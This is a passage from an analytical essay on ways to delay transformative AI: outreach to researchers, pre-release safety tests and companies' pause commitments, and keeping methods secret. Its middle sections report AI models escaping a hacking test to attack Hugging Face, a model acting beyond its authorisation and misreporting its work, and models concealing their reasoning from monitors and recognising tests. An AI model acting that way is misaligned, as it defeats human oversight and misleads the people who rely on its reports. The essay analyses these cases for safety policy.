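By the crude count used earlier, one person leaving the field for ten years delays AGI by about three hours. A year spent on such conversations would have to produce ten resignations to match a year of safety research. If someone talked to 100 researchers in that year, one in ten would have to leave the field. Many more might say afterwards that the conversation had changed their minds, but these would be self-reports, and most of them would presumably keep their jobs.

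Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that many advocates could make a good case for working on AI alignment. In a comment under *Ways to buy time*, he reported asking at least 19 people to make that case to him. Two gave arguments that he didn't find clearly flawed, one that AI risk is "non-trivially likely" and the other that it is speculative but worth investigating. Many of the rest couldn't give a good reason why a larger version of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, would behave differently from the original, which mostly did what its users wanted when it was able to. Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could make the case to his satisfaction, and perhaps 20 if they had to write it down beforehand and defend it unchanged.

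Shah expected little benefit even if flawed arguments persuaded researchers. In his experience, people who said AI safety was good rarely did anything about it, and those with wrong beliefs about the problem would work on useless solutions. Widespread false beliefs about AI might still happen to slow it down, but he did not want to rely on that. He had the same worry about public demonstrations of AI misbehaving, because the one that spread furthest would shape the debate and was unlikely to be the most accurate. He liked most of the remaining proposals on the list, such as safety standards and meetings between companies, but thought the companies' own safety teams were already doing this work and were much better placed to do it.

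None of the three authors answered Shah in the comments, but other readers did. One thought he could learn to make a convincing case within one to three months, and had never needed to because his research didn't depend on it. Another, LawrenceC, had tried a similar test and found that people often misquoted the machine-learning literature, but he thought Shah underrated the value of a general sense in the field that the risk is real. Shah replied that people with only a general sense of the risk can settle on the wrong remedy, such as keeping AI away from nuclear weapons while ignoring general-purpose models. In January 2024 another reader conceded that Shah had been partly right. As far as this reader could tell, educated left-leaning people online had concluded that AI art was bad and that talk of extinction was industry hype.

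Shah's test measures whether an argument satisfies one demanding expert, not whether it would make an engineer resign or a company wait. With only nineteen people, the result is also consistent with any success rate from 1% to 33%. The test is better evidence for his narrower claim that recruiting hundreds of new persuaders would lower the quality of the arguments researchers hear.

### Warnings as recruitment

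Oliver Habryka had a reason for his warning that outreach draws people into building AI. In his comment under the first post by Larsen and colleagues, he argued that those who hear how powerful AGI will be want a seat at the table when others decide how to use it. He thought this missed the main danger, an accident, in which the builders' intentions would hardly matter. He said much the same about talented safety people who had joined AI companies to gain influence. In his view they had mostly helped to build AGI faster and had rarely changed a company's course. (Shah would distinguish here between joining a safety team and joining the people who make models stronger.)

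Habryka also worried that political campaigns tempt people to exaggerate or lie, which drives away those with the most integrity and muddles the campaigners' own thinking. He thought that rewriting safety arguments to suit machine-learning papers had already led readers to believe OpenAI's language models were successfully "aligned". Another reader asked why one shouldn't sacrifice a little integrity when the world is at stake. Habryka answered that clear judgement would be most valuable when AI had thrown the world into confusion, and that each small sacrifice makes the next one easier. He counted buying time among the best uses of his own time, but the idea of a community of 10,000 people all attempting it frightened him.

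*Ways to buy time* accepts much of this criticism. It asks anyone doing outreach to watch for signs that the work is speeding AI up or clouding their own thinking, and to get in touch before trying anything risky. The first post had already responded on honesty. It argued that some claims, such as that an AI system can learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended, were well supported, and that most machine-learning researchers had never engaged with them. It added that outreach would also show safety researchers where they were wrong. Neither post estimates how much sooner transformative AI might arrive because of the people recruited.

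Several founders fit Habryka's description. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he and Musk helped found OpenAI. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and founded another AI company, xAI, the same year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic as a middle way between building AI recklessly and leaving it to authoritarian powers. Grace had mentioned safety people who went on to run AI companies as a sign that the builders already saw the risk, but they are at least as good evidence for Habryka's view.

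But the cases don't show that warnings recruit more people than they deter. People who stay out of AI because of a warning go unnoticed, since they don't found AI companies. The founders might also have built AI anyway. Amodei says he has worked on it for twelve years because it could dramatically improve human life, a reason he would have had without any warnings.

Someone who founds an AI company can shorten the time before transformative AI far more than an ordinary recruit. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto regards OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies that now dominate the frontier. If, hypothetically, Anthropic is two months behind OpenAI and the next rival is six months behind, OpenAI can delay the frontier by only two months by stopping alone, but could have delayed it by up to six if Anthropic didn't exist. Anthropic's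 caution may offset some of this loss, since a second-placed company that wants to slow down is a better partner for an agreement than one that doesn't. Still, if warnings inspired even one such company, the time lost could outweigh the time gained from many resignations.

### Who changed Amodei's mind?

Amodei is the obvious candidate for someone whom outreach persuaded. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down, but in the same essay he linked to proposals from 2023, including the pause letter, and said they "made little sense back then". He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so pausing to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

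He says two things convinced him: AI systems had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His view had already been shifting. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January he was still criticising the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024, but wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023.

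By his own account, Amodei was persuaded by the models rather than by campaigners. Chief executives have reasons to prefer that explanation, and there were other influences. Business Standard points to two Anthropic employees who had recently resigned with public warnings, and employees of AI companies had issued a statement in July. According to Alberto, some readers saw the essay as marketing before a share sale.

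The timing suggests that incidents did more than campaigning to change Amodei's mind. He came to support a slowdown more than three years after the pause letter, but only about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Yet someone who had never heard the arguments about misaligned AI might have taken the attack for an ordinary security failure, so perhaps he needed both the arguments and the attack to change his mind. In that case, the whole of any delay that follows could be credited to the campaigners and also to the attack, and adding the two together would count it twice.

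Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly backed Amodei's call. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed that year's public statement on extinction. Early outreach may have prepared all four to respond when the evidence came, or they may have been worried long before anyone asked them to sign.

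## Tests that can stop a model: from a 2022 proposal to GPT-6.1 Astra

Amodei changed his mind after AI systems misbehaved in the real world. Since 2022, some researchers have tried to get that kind of evidence earlier and under controlled conditions. They test a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving its users. If the developer has promised in advance to act on a bad result, it should then delay release or training until it can handle the danger.

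Larsen and his co-authors were especially keen on the Evaluations Project, which Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, ran at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Ways to buy time* illustrates the idea with Magma, an invented company that leads the field and worries about safety. Magma asks ARC to test a model it is about to release. ARC finds, for example, that the model deceives people in some situations or pursues the wrong goals in circumstances unlike its training. Magma postpones the release and works with ARC to improve the model. Larsen and his colleagues thought such a result could, at best, slow several companies by years.

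Barnes's team tried something close to this on GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. It tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. They were ineffective at it, so the results gave OpenAI no reason to postpone the release. The team left ARC that year and became METR, the source of the time-horizon figures. METR can publish its findings but has no power to hold a model back, so whether a result delays a release depends on what the developer has promised.

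### What the companies promised

Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, when it committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its safety procedures. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), borrowed from the biosafety rules of American laboratories. As Infobae describes them, an ASL-2 model can give instructions for making biological weapons, but unreliably and in no more detail than an internet search. An ASL-3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic has to strengthen its security and block dangerous answers. If it can't do so immediately, it must find a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

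The 2023 version also covered training. Anthropic had to test for the next level's abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, even during a training run, and at least every three months. (At the growth rate of 15x a year used earlier, effective compute grows fourfold in about six months.) If a model reached ASL-3 before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic would have to stop scaling until they were. The length of the delay therefore depended on how far safety work had fallen behind, and there would be no delay if the protections were always ready in time.

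OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. OpenAI said that if its models reached a "critical" threshold, it would halt further development until strong safeguards were in place. Meta said it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. In an August 2026 letter, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted all three companies' promises and demanded that they pause. Anthropic had dropped its pledge almost six months earlier.

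Under version 3.0 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic argued that when a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The 2023 policy had already allowed the company to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, but version 3.0 lets it continue because of ordinary competition.

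Version 3.0 withdrew Anthropic's promise to pause when it isn't ahead. This gave up less time than it might seem because, by the rule for a single developer's pause, a company that isn't ahead can't delay the frontier by stopping. But its pause could have made the leader's pause more effective, giving the leader more room to be careful. In the earlier example, Anthropic is two months behind OpenAI and the next rival is six months behind. If a test result obliged Anthropic to stop as well, the longest delay OpenAI could cause would rise from two months to six.

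### A week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. He told them to test it rigorously for as long as they needed, although rivals were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay "painful", according to Infobae.

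The decision followed directly from a safety concern, so cause and effect are unusually clear in this case. But it delayed only the release. Anthropic had already trained the model, and there is no sign that work on its successors stopped that week. A true one-week delay to transformative AI would have given each of the about 600 alignment researchers at the time an extra week, which adds up to more than eleven years of one person's research. Delaying only customers' access for a week is worth almost none of that.

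### Safeguards instead of waiting

Three months later, Anthropic could not rule out that its next major model, Claude Opus 4, had reached ASL-3. It had been preparing for this, so it activated the ASL-3 protections and released the model on the same day. The policy required no further wait once the protections were in place.

OpenAI faced a more serious result in August 2026, when it invoked its critical threshold because of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. It had promised that if this happened, it would halt development until it had strong safeguards. It locked the model down, but thezvi observed that it had no interest in an extended pause. On 3 September, less than a month after OpenAI first raised the possibility, it began releasing Astra to a limited set of customers. Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the model's extra security checks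 could interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether its safeguards were strong enough, which OpenAI itself judged.

Adding safeguards is a reasonable response to the danger that customers will misuse a model, but it does little about the danger that the model will speed up the development of its successors. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, was OpenAI's first public model to meet its High threshold for self-improvement, one level below Critical. OpenAI had tested whether the model could diagnose failed research experiments, write faster programs for its chips, and train or improve other AI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, describes a huge jump on a test of how quickly the model could train a small language model. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and stronger containment, and released the model.

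### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Between those two releases, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it had scrapped the release because internal tests had shown that the model did not meet its safety standards. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it described its work to users. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, and it did not always report accurately what it had done.

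GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify, but it improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. The two results may be connected. Digital Trends's *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain saying it was hard to balance keeping a model within its permissions against letting it push through obstacles. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision not to launch a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

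OpenAI kept the base model, which it trains further to make the finished product. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to use this model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problems and reward the correct behaviour in training. So the tests delayed a release, but training continued with better information about what needed fixing.

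OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the cancellation, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.1's planned release date could have been any day in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for an improved Astra. This range may overstate the delay. If OpenAI had always meant to release GPT-6.2 in November, customers missed one update and everything after it came on time.

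The replacement had not clearly solved the problem, either. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is close to one of the faults for which it had shelved GPT-6.1. (The comparison is with GPT-6, so the new model may still be much better than the shelved one.)

Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company too, but that it set "an extremely high bar" for models it shipped to users. This implies a lower bar for internal use, and internal use is what could speed up research on the next model.

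### Tests and accidents

Real incidents, rather than planned tests, have interrupted training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay inside the test environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The planned test produced the striking evidence that Larsen and his co-authors had hoped for, but only because it went badly wrong. METR, whose founders had wanted to catch such behaviour beforehand, later investigated the incident.

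OpenAI paused some model development in August, partly to make sure it could monitor its models. In September another model gained access to the internet during training, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*), so the training pause cannot be credited to the tests that stopped Astra's release.

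One reason for the difference is where the problem appeared. After a bad result on a pre-release test, a company has to decide whether customers should have the model, but if a model escapes during testing or training, the company has to decide whether it can safely keep running and training such models at all. An incident is also harder to dismiss as an artefact of an unrealistic test, particularly when the victim is another company.

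Outsiders also reacted more strongly. After the Hugging Face attack, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said he didn't think it was rational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to work on making AI more capable. He argued that if one person or company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. thezvi did not go that far but was much less sure than he had been two weeks before. Florida's attorney general asked a state court to prevent OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

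Incidents and tests also influence each other. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the Hugging Face attack and eight days after the September escape, when another model that ignored its limits would have been especially embarrassing. In June, before either incident, it might have released a model with the same test results. OpenAI also used the attack as the basis for a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's own simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, which suggests that a perfect score on a test based on one incident is weak evidence that a model won't cause a different one.

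The pause in September was short because OpenAI knew what to repair. It patched the software, tightened its network restrictions, cut off internet access and resumed training. A delay of years would require a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, or a company willing to stop until someone does. GPT-6 Astra came close to having such a flaw. OpenAI said the model was more likely than earlier ones to conceal or disguise its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor, although it could not yet do this consistently on complicated problems. Bensinger reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned on the day of the release that more intelligence did not guarantee better alignment. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

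Still, it isn't sensible to wait for accidents. They harm people, nobody can choose when they happen, and the worst ones might leave no opportunity to slow down afterwards. If a model could cause a catastrophe the first time it escapes, a test beforehand may be the only warning.

### Do tests make scaling respectable?

When Anthropic published its policy in 2023, some people who wanted a pause thought it would do harm. Siméon Campos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, argued that such policies were poor risk management and could give governments the false impression that companies had the danger under control. On this view, a test that the developer designs, runs and marks itself mostly serves to justify further development. Each pass makes it look responsible to build the next, larger model, and the involvement of safety researchers adds credibility. A failed test can also help the developer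 by showing it how to improve its product.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that such policies were a better way to get a pause. A scaling policy specifies in advance the condition for resuming development, which a demand to stop now leaves open. Companies will also agree more readily to stop at a threshold they have not reached than to stop today. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, supported the policies as an improvement on what companies would otherwise do, but said a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further.

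Version 3.0 has weakened Hubinger's argument. Companies can more easily promise to stop at a threshold when it is distant, but they can also more easily withdraw the promise before they reach it. But the critics have not shown that tests speed anything up. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, three years before Anthropic's policy, so companies evidently did not need the tests as an excuse. Tests would more likely do harm if governments trusted the companies and therefore failed to pass laws, and nobody has measured that effect. Published promises are also useful after a company breaks or drops them, since they gave Sanders something more specific to demand than general caution.

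Both sides need the tests to measure what they are meant to, and this is becoming harder. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a surprising case in which models that reasoned a lot about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in practice, so the scores remained useful for comparing models, but they are less useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI also worries that a model helping with research could alter the evaluation code or the results.

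An alternative is to put the burden of proof on the developer. The AI Futures Project has proposed several options for slowing the American frontier, including a requirement for safety cases, in which a developer must argue in detail that a system is safe before going ahead. thezvi finds this the most interesting of the options, though harder to carry out than some others. Under present policies, a company may continue unless a test shows danger. If it had to make a safety case, a test that was too easy or that the model had recognized as a test would count against continuing. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to conceal its reasoning would also count against continuing if the company's argument for safety relied on being able to read that reasoning.

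## Keeping methods and models private: from GPT-2 to today's closed laboratories

A company can slow its rivals without slowing itself by keeping what it has learned private. If it publishes a way to train models with half the computation, everyone else can soon use it. Otherwise, rivals need twice as much computation until they discover the method themselves, hire someone who knows it or find an alternative. Larsen and colleagues included less publishing among the changes that would delay AGI. They thought that a general slowdown in publishing would be safer than slowing only the most careful companies, because it affects the whole field.

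A laboratory can withhold a method, the knowledge of how to train a better model. It can also publish the method but withhold the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone else would need to run or alter the model. Or it can delay publishing a paper, so that rivals learn the method some months later. Withholding weights mainly limits who can use an existing model. To slow research on the next one, a laboratory has to keep its methods private, at least for a while.

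### GPT-2

The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 while withholding the training data, the training code and most of the weights. OpenAI had trained four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it released the smallest first and the rest in stages.

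| 2019 | Version OpenAI released | What other groups did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington announced GROVER, a similar model, and withheld its large versions |
| August | 774 million | Nvidia trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters; students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2 |
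| November | 1.5 billion | Other groups had already released larger models |

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019), after holding it back for nearly nine months. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes two of these efforts. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The students at Brown published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. The public could therefore download a similar model about six months after the announcement, instead of waiting nearly nine.

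*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI as hoping to "buy time" to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. None of these postpones a stronger model, and the delay to transformative AI was probably zero. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-2 at the start, Nvidia built a version more than five times as large, and in May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large as GPT-2.

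The wait did produce some research. Readers in a Cornell study rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the next-largest version, and this made OpenAI more willing to release it. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it could not monitor the most skilled groups, who could have built their own model anyway. Solaiman and colleagues thought the online discussion of misuse they did find came from press attention to the announcement that the model was too dangerous to release.

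Weights can also leak. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion gradually, starting with a version that people could use only through a website. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### What one secret is worth

Larsen and his co-authors were writing about methods rather than weights. Their example is PaLM, a language model Google described in 2022. Each layer of a standard transformer does two calculations in turn, but PaLM's layers did both at once, which made training about 15% faster. Google had taken this idea from GPT-J, an open model that the volunteer group EleutherAI released in 2021. They argue that if nobody had published the idea, Google would have had to train PaLM at the slower speed.

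If the efficiency of methods grows by a factor of *a* each year, a 15% gain equals log 1.15 / log *a* years of progress. That is about 46 days if efficiency grows 3x a year and 28 days if it grows 6x. But computation is growing too, so the field can make up for the missing trick sooner by getting 15% more effective compute from other sources. If computation grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, this takes 19 days.

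Even a 19-day delay requires that nobody rediscovers the trick before transformative AI arrives. If someone does, efficiency returns to its old path and the delay disappears, apart from the effect of any experiments that companies couldn't afford in the meantime. Developers who don't use parallel layers would have lost nothing.

A permanent policy of delaying publication could slow progress more than keeping a single discovery secret. Suppose that four companies contribute equally to better methods, and each now withholds its discoveries for six months. Every company then has its own latest ideas and the other three companies' ideas from six months ago, which puts it 4.5 months behind in methods. Methods supply about 41% of the growth in effective compute at the rates above, so a given threshold arrives about 1.8 months late. The delay would be shorter if companies rediscovered each other's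 ideas, and longer if researchers needed each other's latest ideas to come up with new ones.

### Which papers would matter

This calculation assumes that methods improve through a steady stream of equal contributions, but past gains were uneven. Gundlach and colleagues combined their experiments with published estimates and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of that gain came from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer. Another 16% came from a new rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended that developers spend most of any extra computation on size. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper showed that size and data should grow in equal proportion.

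Most of the other changes each improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, and their gains overlapped. In one set of experiments, multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold one.

At 2023 levels of computation, the Chinchilla rule was worth a factor of 3.7 if developers had followed the old rule and then switched, which is uncertain. By the same arithmetic as for PaLM, hiding it forever would have set the field's methods back by 14 months and delayed a threshold by almost six months, over nine times the effect of hiding the parallel layers. Since researchers at Google also invented the transformer, two decisions by one corporate group could have mattered more than thousands of others. However, such a valuable idea is hard to keep secret for long, because any rival with enough chips could have repeated the experiments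 behind the 2020 rule and noticed the mistake.

It would also have been hard to know which papers to withhold. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that the transformer, even in its early form with the old rule, was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 levels of computation and 352 times at 2023 levels. A method that greatly improves large training runs may look unimpressive in the small ones where researchers first try it. Anyone vetting papers in 2017 would have had to guess how well a method would work at a scale nobody had tried.

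These shares are uncertain. The experiments used tiny models, with at most about 29 million parameters, and covered innovations only up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. They also fall short of explaining the 22,000-fold gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by a factor of 6.5. Many small ideas might account for part of that gap. The 2024 paper found little sign of methods whose advantage grows with scale, though it relied on statistical fits to existing models rather than experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees with Gundlach but offers another explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large runs because companies were building large runs. If so, researchers might have found a different big idea had the transformer been kept secret.

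### Three laboratories that published less

*Ways to buy time* cites Anthropic as an example of restraint because the company had committed not to publish capabilities beyond the state of the art and hoped others would follow. Anthropic had a first version of its model Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had already shown the public what such systems could do. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. This release broke the commitment if publishing a capability includes selling a model that has it, but Anthropic seems largely to have kept its word if publishing means explaining how to build one. The original motive was safety, but a company competing for customers would keep its methods private anyway, so Anthropic's secrecy today is weak evidence of its reasons.

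The other example is Conjecture, a small London company. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could bring AGI closer, such as code or theory that helps train networks faster. It even covers Conjecture's interest in techniques others have already published, since revealing that interest might draw attention to them. Each project is secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to named groups. Anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, including senior managers. New technical work that could conceivably improve capabilities starts out secret, because it is usually unclear in advance which ideas are dangerous.

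The lists are short because a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%.

Conjecture's motive was clearly safety, and its policy explicitly excludes secrets that only protect the company's reputation. Connor Leahy, the former student who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, ran the company. He had also co-founded EleutherAI, which continued to work in the open after Conjecture adopted its rules. Outsiders can't tell what Conjecture withheld, but it was small and never reached the frontier, so it probably had few methods that the leading laboratories lacked.

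In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the new rules, which required several approvals and made some papers wait six months. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today (quoted in Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

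The scientists said the purpose was to protect Google's competitive edge. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, warned that the restrictions would hinder technological progress. That would buy time, but probably not much. If DeepMind supplies a quarter of all new methods, a six-month embargo puts its rivals 1.5 months behind in methods and delays them by about 18 days, without delaying DeepMind at all. Since Google had commercial reasons for the embargo, people who campaign for secrecy on safety grounds can't take credit for those days.

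DeepMind has since moved further from its old way of working. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning system for predicting protein shapes, as part of a new research strategy (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*). Google still gives away the weights of its smaller Gemma models, which people have downloaded more than 900 million times, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. OpenAI did roughly the reverse with GPT-2, describing the method in a paper but withholding most of the weights.

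### Four months behind

The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives some idea of how long secrets last. If the leading companies kept valuable methods to themselves for years, these models should be falling further and further behind. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with three months in an earlier comparison. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found a gap of about 4.4 months using METR's time horizons, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports. (Mozilla campaigns for open models.)

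The lag varies a lot by model and skill. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The leading companies now publish far less than they did in 2019, but these figures don't show that secrecy has become much more effective.

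OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 comes close to a direct test of how long secrecy can delay competitors. The model was trained to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI did not explain how it had done so. The Chinese company DeepSeek later released R1, an open-weight model that performed as well. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap between the two releases at 4.3 months, so OpenAI's secrecy kept others from that level of performance for less than five months.

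But the lag measures performance, not knowledge. A follower can match a leader's scores by training on its outputs, without learning its method. It can also know the method and still come late because it has fewer chips. The lag is usually counted from the day a closed model goes on sale, which may be months after its developer began using it, so the real lag is longer. Popular tests may also understate the lag. On recognising the steps of IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, which is a less obvious skill to train for, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the followers about seven months behind.

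Chips probably account for much of the gap. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on a general knowledge test came from training computation, methods shared across the field and the developer's own methods. For the best models, computation explained 80 to 90% of the performance. Private methods mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

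The 80 to 90% figure may be too high. It rests partly on a 5,000-fold rise in computation from Llama 2, an open model well behind GPT-4, to GPT-4.5. The usual fivefold annual growth would have produced a far smaller rise. Still, if computation matters even half as much as estimated, secrecy alone won't hold back a well-funded rival for long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise predicts that private methods will slow smaller developers but not stop them from catching up eventually, provided the field keeps sharing some of its progress.

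The leader determines when transformative AI arrives, so a longer lag would let it pause for longer before rivals catch up but would not itself cause a delay. If secrecy stretches the lead from four months to six, the longest delay the leader can cause by pausing alone grows by two months. This could exceed the few weeks that secrecy gains directly, but only if the leader uses the extra time to slow down.

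### What secrecy costs

Safety researchers outside the companies are among the first people harmed by secrecy. They can usually work without knowing how a model was trained, but they need its weights to study its internals. In 2019 OpenAI gave four research institutions access to GPT-2 after long negotiations over legal terms. The 2021 report on foundation models suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't have to fear losing it after an unflattering result. Open-weight models help, but the best are now so large that few academics can run them. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3, for example, uses at least 64 specialised chips.

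This loss can easily cancel the gain. If secrecy delays transformative AI by 19 days when five years remain, but makes safety researchers 1% less productive during those five years, the loss of about 18 days' worth of work offsets nearly all of the delay. Withholding a training trick may well gain more time than it loses, but withholding every model from outside study probably wouldn't.

Secrecy also hides the pace of progress from the public and from other laboratories. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI didn't know how soon others would have something similar, and afterwards it could rarely find out how far their replications had got. Solaiman and her co-authors concluded that private results hinder coordination. Former DeepMind researchers say the company held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding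 AI research for competitive advantage*. Hiding such results does little to slow anyone's training and leaves governments with a more favorable view of the models than the companies have.

A company can avoid most of this harm by publishing what its models can do, and where they fail, without explaining how it trained them. Rivals will still try harder to do something once they learn it is possible, but they learn that anyway once the model is on sale.

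Chinese laboratories limit what American secrecy can achieve. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of how it trained the model, so companies that had kept their own reasoning methods private could read that account for free. Most open-weight releases reveal less. Mozilla counted 16 notable ones, and none came with the full information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

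Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so the leading American companies probably already know much of what Chinese developers publish. This openness therefore helps followers catch up more than it advances the frontier. That makes it harder for an American company to build a long lead through secrecy, and so leaves it less time for a later pause.

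## Companies that postponed their own training in 2026

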